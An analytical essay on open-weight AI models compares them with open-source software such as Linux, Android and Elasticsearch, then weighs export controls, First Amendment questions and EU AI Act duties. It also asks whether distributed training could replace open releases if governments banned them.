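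Google has since kept more of Android's development to itself. It develops new releases in private (Winaero), and in 2026 it began publishing the source code only twice a year instead of with nearly every release (Android Authority, 2026). It also decided to require developers to register their apps, starting on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027 (Android Developers Blog, 2026). A program on each certified phone checks the registration. People can still install an unregistered app, but they must either connect the phone to a computer or turn on developer mode, restart, wait 24 hours and confirm their choice (The Hacker News, 2026).

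Android's code has been more useful to Google's rivals in China than elsewhere, because most of Google's services are blocked there and manufacturers sell phones with other app stores. Copying the code was enough to become independent of Google only where people didn't need the Play Store. An AI company could likewise publish a model's weights and still control its users through its app, their stored history, or connections to other software.

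### Databases and the clouds

MongoDB, which makes a database, and Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, both published their code and hoped to earn money from support and hosting. But cloud companies could host the same software, and Amazon built a large business on Elasticsearch without having to pay Elastic for the code. Long predicts that labs that publish their weights will have the same problem.

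In October 2018, MongoDB changed its license so that anyone selling the database as a service would have to publish nearly all the code that ran the service. Elastic made a similar change to Elasticsearch's license in January 2021. Neither change stopped Amazon from offering a competing product. In January 2019 it launched a database that worked with programs written for MongoDB, and in 2021 it copied the last open version of Elasticsearch and developed it as OpenSearch. When Redis, another database company, restricted its license in March 2024, several of its contributors started a copy called Valkey about a week later, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Elastic and Redis have since brought back an open-source license as an option, and both signed the July letter.

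The owners could change the terms for new versions but couldn't take back the old ones, so their customers always had a version that someone, usually Amazon, was still improving. The right to continue a project is most useful to those who can pay a team of programmers. In these cases it protected customers from a small company, partly by strengthening a very large one.

Moonshot's special terms for large hosts of Kimi K3 are a milder version of MongoDB's license restrictions on cloud providers. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, hosts could keep serving K3, but they would find it much harder to keep improving it for years, as Amazon did with its fork of Elasticsearch.

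### Who writes Linux, and why they pay

All four cases depended on the right to fork, which is the right to copy a project and continue it without its owner. Valloppillil saw this as the main reason Microsoft couldn't scare customers away from open source. A commercial program can disappear with its maker, but the source code of an open program like Apache could be in millions of places. One customer running an online shop on Apache told him that one or two of the shop's own developers could maintain Apache indefinitely if necessary.

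People seldom need to use their right to take open-source code and start their own version. Valloppillil noted that a breakaway version of Linux would have trouble keeping up, because most contributors would stay with the original. But Torvalds and his colleagues know that others could leave with the code, which gives them a good reason to treat contributors fairly.

Most Linux kernel developers are paid for their work. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,344 changes to the kernel in one 70-day cycle, by 2,141 developers working for at least 227 employers. Intel's staff wrote 11.1% of the changes, Google's 7.7% and Red Hat's 5.8%. People known to have no employer wrote 3.9%, and another 9.8% came from people whose employer Corbet couldn't identify, so volunteers wrote at most about 14%. ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016) reports the Linux Foundation's finding that volunteers'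 share fell from 11.8% in 2014 to 7.7% in 2016, when more than half of new developers were paid from their first contribution.

These companies fund Linux for their own reasons. Intel wants it to run well on Intel's chips. Red Hat and its competitor Caldera were already funding full-time developers in 1998. According to a passage of the Microsoft memo quoted by Webster (1998) in *InfoWorld*, each expected to earn more from a bigger Linux market than from fighting the other for a small one. A company's influence can exceed its share of contributions, since Meta's staff wrote only 2.6% of the recent changes but gave 11.8% of the approvals by someone other than the author. Still, no company comes close to a majority of either.

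Artzi is right that training takes expensive hardware as well as labor, but labor on the scale of Linux isn't cheap either. If all 2,141 developers worked on the kernel full time at $200,000 a year, the cost would be about

2,141 × $200,000 ≈ $430 million a year.

Most of them do much less than that. But even a quarter of that amount would pay for more than 30 training runs like K2-Horizon's main one.

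The bigger difference is that Linux development can be funded in small pieces, each useful to whoever pays for it. When Intel's engineers write a driver for a new chip, Intel benefits as soon as the kernel includes it, whether or not anyone else contributes that month. A company that paid for a twentieth of Kimi K3's training would have nothing it could use until others had paid for the rest.

### How weights differ from code

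People can copy weights as freely as code, and no owner can recall them, but code is easier to repair because programmers can read it. When the TearDrop attack on networked computers appeared, Linux programmers had a fix available in less than 24 hours, according to the Microsoft memo. Someone could find the faulty lines, correct them and explain the correction to everyone else. Withers (2024) points out in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that nobody can read a model's weights as a set of instructions, that isolating a particular bug or backdoor is impractical, and that even a well-understood weakness can be hard to repair.

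Open weights are a little like Internet Explorer, which Microsoft gave away as a finished program without its source code. But people with a model's weights can do much more than Internet Explorer's users could, because they can change the model through further training without understanding exactly how it works. Developers trained away many of DeepSeek-R1's refusals, then had to retest the whole model because training on one subject can affect others.

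For the same reason, it's hard to combine different people's improvements. Suppose two people fine-tune the same model, one for law and one for medicine, and each publishes a low-rank adapter. Someone who adds both to a matrix W gets

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

For an input x, such as a question about a contract, the output is then

W′x = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x.

The lawyer tested the model without the last term, which comes from the medical adapter. Unless that term is zero for every legal question, the medical adapter changes the legal answers too. Later layers process the changed output, so a small interference can grow. In Linux, by contrast, the code for a particular printer runs only when someone uses that printer.

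Models trained separately from the start are even harder to combine. One model might use its first internal unit to detect French and its second to detect German, while another does the reverse. Both models work, but if their weights are averaged, each unit responds halfway to both languages and doesn't distinguish between them.

Merging can work when models share a recent ancestor, as K2-Horizon's specialists did. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo can average changes from many machines for the same reason, but the machines are all used to train one model under one plan. So distributed training can combine many people's computing power, but it has no good way to combine models they developed independently.

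### Whether outsiders could continue a model

Someone who forks a program starts with all the work already in it. People who download a model have the same advantage, as long as they continue from its weights and don't begin again. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters on each token, so training it on another trillion tokens, enough to cover a great deal of new science, news and code, would take

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

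That would cost about $900,000 at the chip speed and rent assumed for K2-Horizon. The team would need at least 320 H200s to hold the model during training, and with that many the job would take about two months. Many companies could afford this, and it would keep an abandoned model from going badly out of date.

It would be much like maintaining an old version of a program. Moonshot hasn't published its training data, and a model trained only on new text can lose earlier skills, so the team would also have to assemble a substitute for the old data. The model would still have K3's size and design. Cursor eventually wanted more than that and began training its own model.

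Post-training is closer to ordinary open-source development, because much of the work is writing tasks and automatic checkers, which are software. Someone can add a checker for tax calculations to Prime Intellect's public collection without changing the one for chemistry, and any lab can use both. Such collections can grow as Linux did, with each contributor adding what their work requires. Somebody still has to pay for a training run that uses them to improve a model, but for a narrow skill that may cost only a few hundred dollars, as in Miahi's run on Macs.

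For a new base model, distributed training could in principle restore what is missing. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, or 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed of Covenant's twenty peers, another run of that size would take

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or 2.3 years. Two hundred peers could do it in about 12 weeks if the larger group caused no extra loss of quality. At $50 an hour for each machine, each peer would pay about $100,000. That is a small enough sum for many companies to contribute without much thought, as they do with Linux.

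But 200 companies willing to spend $100,000 each could also pool the money and rent a cluster. On the K2-Horizon assumptions, the same amount of training would cost about $8 million there, or $40,000 per company. Distributed training helps if the participants already own suitable machines, or if they don't trust anyone to run the cluster. It doesn't give them a new reason to contribute to a model that others will get for free, and the organizers still choose what to train. Linux avoids both problems because its contributors decide what to write, and usually write what they need.

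### How the precedent could still hold

Open-source software once faced doubts similar to those about open models. Valloppillil wrote that complexity had been a barrier to open source, because only commercial teams had been able to build very large systems. By 1998, though, open-source developers had written an operating system and a graphical interface of more than a million lines. They had a clear goal, "recreate Unix", and could learn from its mistakes, so they didn't need to invent everything. Open-model developers can similarly aim at what closed labs have already shown to be possible.

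Predictions that open models would fall behind have also held up poorly so far. In April 2024, Withers warned that rising costs, secrecy and a shortage of good data might widen the gap between open and closed models. Two years later, open models were about four months behind on average. Withers was right that costs would rise, but underestimated how many companies, especially in China, would pay them and publish the results.

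The cost of matching any fixed level of ability also falls quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a training run costs C today, matching it in t years would then cost

C / 2^(1.5t).

A model that costs $700 million to train now would cost about $88 million to match in two years and $11 million in four, even without cheaper chips. Outsiders may not get all of these savings, because labs keep some of their best methods secret. But a group of universities or mid-sized companies could afford $11 million, and they could keep developing the model without Meta, Moonshot or anyone else.

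By then they would be matching a four-year-old model, and whether that is good enough depends on the job. Valloppillil thought open source had done well on servers because servers used simple, standard protocols, and suggested that Microsoft could keep it out by extending those protocols and inventing new ones. Apache had time to catch up because sending a web page remained much the same task from year to year. The demands of translating documents or answering routine customer questions may also stop changing much, and free models could then keep that work permanently. People who use AI to write software or do research keep asking for more than last year's model could do, so free models may always lag behind what they need.

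## Restrictions on open release, and distributed training as a fallback

In early December 2026, companies could still legally publish strong models in China, the United States and the European Union. All three governments had ways to make this harder, and China had just drafted detailed rules for its labs. If governments stopped open release, people would have only the copies they had already downloaded and whatever they could train themselves.

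### China's draft export list

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a license. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a large model would need a license if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
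- it ranks in the world's top ten on the main public evaluations at the time of export

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a new model of its size would need a license. The compute test is much harder to meet. K3 uses 104 billion parameters on each token, so its developers would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The ranking test moves with the frontier, so a lab could publish freely while it trailed and need a license once it caught up.

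The ministries would ban some exports completely, including technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, but they made large exceptions for open models. The commerce ministry explained these exceptions in answers to reporters, published by ifeng as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Technology that is already public is exempt. A new open release of a restricted model would need a license, but the ministry would grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the company applied. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through an API, website or app, because the model itself would stay on the company's servers.

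By contrast, a Chinese lab would need an ordinary license to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers, so releasing the weights publicly would be easier than selling them to one bank. Keeping the weights and selling access would be easiest, but it would leave customers as dependent on the lab as Claude's customers are on Anthropic.

Companies must already register before they export any of the listed technologies, and name the recipient, country, intended use and expected price, according to the commerce ministry's official text, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, so the registration requirement hasn't stopped even a model well above the size limit. Public comment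 on the draft closed on November 15, and no final list seems to have followed by early December.

Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off open models, but isn't doing so. This seems right, because once companies have to apply for a license, the ministry can examine or delay their applications. Officials have also considered going further. Reuters reported in July that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

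### What the United States could do

A voluntary US government program reviews some advanced models before release, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a startup lobby to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks open models should undergo the same safety tests as closed ones, and the government should ban any that fail.

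Export controls are hard to apply to open weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The Biden administration created a control category for model weights that excluded published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department's best chance is therefore to act before publication, by sending the developer a private letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. A license requirement would then effectively ban open release, because a developer can't check the identity of everyone who might download a public file. Just Security similarly warns that identity checks would destroy the core of open access.

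Chinese models come from abroad, so the US government would need other powers to stop them. After Moonshot released K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses to distillation, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a listed company. An American firm running its own copy of K3 supplies nothing to Moonshot, so a listing might discourage cautious companies but would not clearly make their copies illegal. Treasury sanctions cover more kinds of dealings, but Congress has barred the president from using them against "informational materials", which may include weights.

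A 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries looks like a better fit for Chinese weights. Harvard Law Review calls it a poor basis for the order against Anthropic because it was designed for imports, but Chinese weights are imports. The Commerce Department used the 2019 order in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans.

Governments can also refuse to use a model. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and a bill introduced in Congress that year, the No Adversarial AI Act, proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies. These measures don't restrict private customers. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would, by banning imports of Chinese AI technology. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

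The United States could also reduce the supply of open weights by limiting Chinese developers' access to chips, without regulating the weights themselves. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting American chips in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States will have about six times as much AI computing in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to sales of H200 chips, would raise that to 12 times. Since Chinese labs publish the strongest open models, these limits could weaken the next K3 even if every government allowed its release.

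### Whether weights are speech

A law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code without an export license. An appeals court agreed with him that source code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew its opinion and the government settled, but other courts adopted the same reasoning.

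In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that this reasoning doesn't cover weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers, and people publish them mainly so that computers can run them. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. Yet they class limits on open release as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

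Others expect courts to be more protective. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that code is still speech and that free expression requires access to good AI tools. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, so a restriction would have to pass the strictest test courts apply. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

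Rozenshtein has the better argument about the numbers themselves, but he accepts that people may have a right to use a model. He thinks a ban on sharing weights would seldom violate that right, because most people use models through the cloud. This assumes the companies running those models will allow it, but closed services blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in.

Courts might uphold restrictions on releasing weights even if they ruled that weights are speech. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did rather than any message. A narrow law about models that help make biological weapons could survive on similar grounds, but a ban on every open model would be much harder to defend.

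### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act allows open release but attaches duties to it. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation, but they must still do the other two.

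The exemption doesn't apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Some of these duties are harder to meet with open weights, because the developer can't monitor copies running on other people's servers.

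K2-Horizon's largest model took about a quarter of that amount. K3 very probably exceeded the threshold, since it would have needed only 16 trillion training tokens to do so, slightly more than K2-Horizon used. Moonshot would have trouble claiming the exemption for K3 in any case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license isn't open source if some commercial users need separate permission, and Moonshot requires large hosts to get it.

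Under the guidelines, people who adapt a model normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which is far more than fine-tuning takes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer who has published the weights can only stop new downloads.

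### What a ban could reach

A government can stop companies under its authority from publishing new models. It can also order Hugging Face to remove model files and cloud companies to stop running the models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, and the big repositories and hosts are the obvious ones.

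Copies on private machines are much harder to reach. K3's weights fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and someone with a gigabit connection can send them to a friend in about three and a half hours. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would stop law-abiding American companies while criminals downloaded the files from abroad. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where few ordinary users would look for them.

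Both are probably right, so a ban could do little to prevent misuse but be very effective at removing a counterweight. A gang planning a cyberattack needs only one copy and somewhere to run it, but open weights keep prices in check only if thousands of customers can openly threaten to leave OpenAI for a company that hosts K3. If that company closes and the customers' lawyers tell them not to run the model themselves, OpenAI can raise its prices, even though the weights are still on hard drives all over the country.

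The effect of a ban also depends on which country imposes it. If the United States alone banned Chinese models, hosts elsewhere could keep serving European and Asian customers. If China stopped its labs from publishing model weights, everyone could keep the old models, but the labs that now make the best open models would publish no new ones.

### How the copies lose value

Suppose open releases stopped everywhere and people could keep using what they had. In early 2026, open models were about eight points behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, and closed models had recently been gaining about 13 points a year. If that continued, the gap after t years would be

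gap = 8 + (13 − g) × t points,

where g is the number of points a year that people can add to the old models through further training. If they added nothing, the gap would be 34 points after two years. If they managed half the frontier's pace, it would be 21, which is still more than the 18.6 points between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The copies' effect on prices would fade much more slowly for some jobs than for others. In the earlier example of a company automating replies to customers, the open model cost 60 cents a reply in total. A lab could charge up to 40 cents a reply for a closed model that got 4% wrong, and up to 55 cents for one that got 1% wrong. But no lab could charge more than 60 cents for this job, however good its model became, because the company could always go back to its old copy.

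A downloaded model permanently caps the price of work it can already do, as long as using it stays legal. The cap may even fall, since better chips and software make an old model cheaper to run. But it doesn't cover new kinds of work. If closed models learn to run a chemistry laboratory and the old open ones can't, the open models won't limit what labs can charge for that.

### Training a replacement over the internet

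Distributed training is supposed to help when no company will publish a successor. A reasonable target is DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated the speed of Covenant's network, then called Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed, a run of this size would take only 42 days.

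As the batch sizes in Covenant's report showed, that speed is too high. With an average of 16.9 accepted updates per round, Covenant-72B would have needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or 81 days, whereas at Epoch AI's speed it would have taken about six. The network's useful speed was therefore about

4.8 × 10²³ / (7.0 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

which is 13 times slower than Epoch AI's estimate. The hardware also counts against the higher figure. A B200 chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even if all the chips of the 24.4 peers in an average round had run at full speed, they would have reached only 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI may have counted what the chips could do in faster, less precise arithmetic, and not what they delivered.

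The choice of speed makes an enormous difference to how good the fallback looks:

| Speed of the network (FLOP per second) | Basis | Run the size of DeepSeek-V3 | Run the size of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10¹⁷ | Epoch AI's estimate for Templar | 42 days | 18 years |
| 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | Covenant-72B's rounds | 1.5 years | 230 years |
| 9 × 10¹⁵ | Pluralis-8B's 40-day run | 12 years | 1,800 years |

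Networks can grow. At Covenant's speed per chip, about 830 B200s could finish a run the size of DeepSeek-V3 in three months. About 31,000 B200s could finish a run the size of Grok 4 in a year, and renting them at the price of a Covenant peer would cost $1.7 billion. The same run would cost around $700 million in a data center, under the assumptions used for K2-Horizon.

Memory is a more immediate problem than speed. To train DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters with Covenant's design, each participant would need almost 11 terabytes of memory, about as much as 60 B200s have. All the peers in an average Covenant round together had enough chips for about three such participants. Many independent owners would have to split the model among themselves, as Pluralis does, and nobody has shown that this works for a good model of that size.

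Better training methods would reduce the compute needed. If K3 took 10²⁵ FLOP, matching it two years from now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated. Covenant's old network could supply that in seven months if the model fit on its machines. This assumes that researchers keep publishing their methods, which is less likely if open release is restricted.

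But people already have copies of K3. For the first few years after a ban, they would do better to keep training those copies than to start again, and reinforcement learning would let them do much of that training over slow connections. A new model trained in a distributed way would become useful only once it could outperform the updated K3.

### Whether the same law could stop a distributed run

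A government that banned open release could easily find the people who organize distributed training today, because Covenant AI, Pluralis and Prime Intellect are companies with named founders and investors. Covenant AI published its finished model, as DeepSeek does with its own. A law against publishing a model like K3 could therefore apply, unchanged, to an equally capable model produced by distributed training.

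A single order could also stop the runs themselves. Covenant's peers exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage, so an American court could have interrupted the run with an order to one company. The organizers could probably have moved to a foreign provider fairly quickly. Pluralis-8B would have been easier to stop for good, because it depended on Pluralis's own Authorizer and machines.

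A network could remove these weaknesses by using several storage providers and letting contributors admit one another, but it would still need chips. Most people with eight B200s either bought them from a supplier that knows its customers or rent them from a cloud company that keeps records. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, think training across many sites wouldn't hide a frontier run. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for such a run, and cloud companies could share their records to catch a customer who split it among several providers.

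This argument is strong for a run the size of Grok 4 but much weaker for smaller ones. A run on 830 B200s, rented in small groups in a dozen countries, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The closer a distributed run comes to producing a real replacement for a frontier model, the easier it is to find. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning, which needs neither huge sites nor new fiber-optic cables between them, may make monitoring harder.

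The design of the network would also affect which laws applied to it. A ban on publishing weights might not cover the kind of model Pluralis plans, since nobody would publish its weights. But the export exemption for widely available software doesn't cover weights that stay secret, so sending slices of them across a border during training might require an export license. Publishing the weights from an open run like Covenant's might exempt them from export rules, but a ban on open release would forbid publishing them.

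China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining suggests how a crackdown on distributed training might go. China had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining at the time. The network lost about half of its computing power within weeks but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad, and researchers at Cambridge University estimated that about a fifth of mining was soon taking place in China again, in secret. The comparison is limited, however, because miners didn't need an organizer to tell them what to compute, and most of the countries they moved to readily allowed mining.

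The other case is Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that hid where cryptocurrency came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury couldn't sanction programs that nobody owned or could change, but in 2025 a jury convicted one of the developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Nous Research coordinates its training network with similar self-running programs. These programs might keep working after a ban, but Nous Research's staff would have good reason to stop choosing models for the network to train.

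### Insurance or a small remainder

Supporters can reasonably describe distributed training as insurance, which doesn't have to be as good as what it replaces. A government gains less from banning open release if people can train a decent model anyway, so a working network might make a ban less attractive. It might also make labs more careful about raising prices after a ban. But officials and labs would have to believe that the network could produce a useful model before existing copies of open models became obsolete. The engineering is already good enough to make this credible for a mid-sized model that translates documents or answers routine questions.

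The opposite view is that a determined state could reduce distributed training to a few hundred hidden chips, with no legal customers and models years behind the frontier. Such a network would be useful to dissidents and hobbyists, but OpenAI could ignore it when setting prices. The evidence favors this view for models near the frontier, because a network would need tens of thousands of data-center chips to train them, and states already know how to control those chips.

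The need for distributed training depends on how many governments restrict open release together. If only China or only the United States did so, a university in Abu Dhabi or a company in South Korea could still rent an ordinary cluster, train a model the size of K2-Horizon's largest for a few million dollars and publish it. That would be cheaper and easier than training over the internet, so few people would need distributed training. They would need it most if all the countries with large numbers of AI chips agreed to stop open release, and MacCarthy proposes that the United States and China cooperate against dangerous models. But those governments could then act against the organizers, the cloud companies and the owners of the chips, and a distributed run would have few places left to move to.
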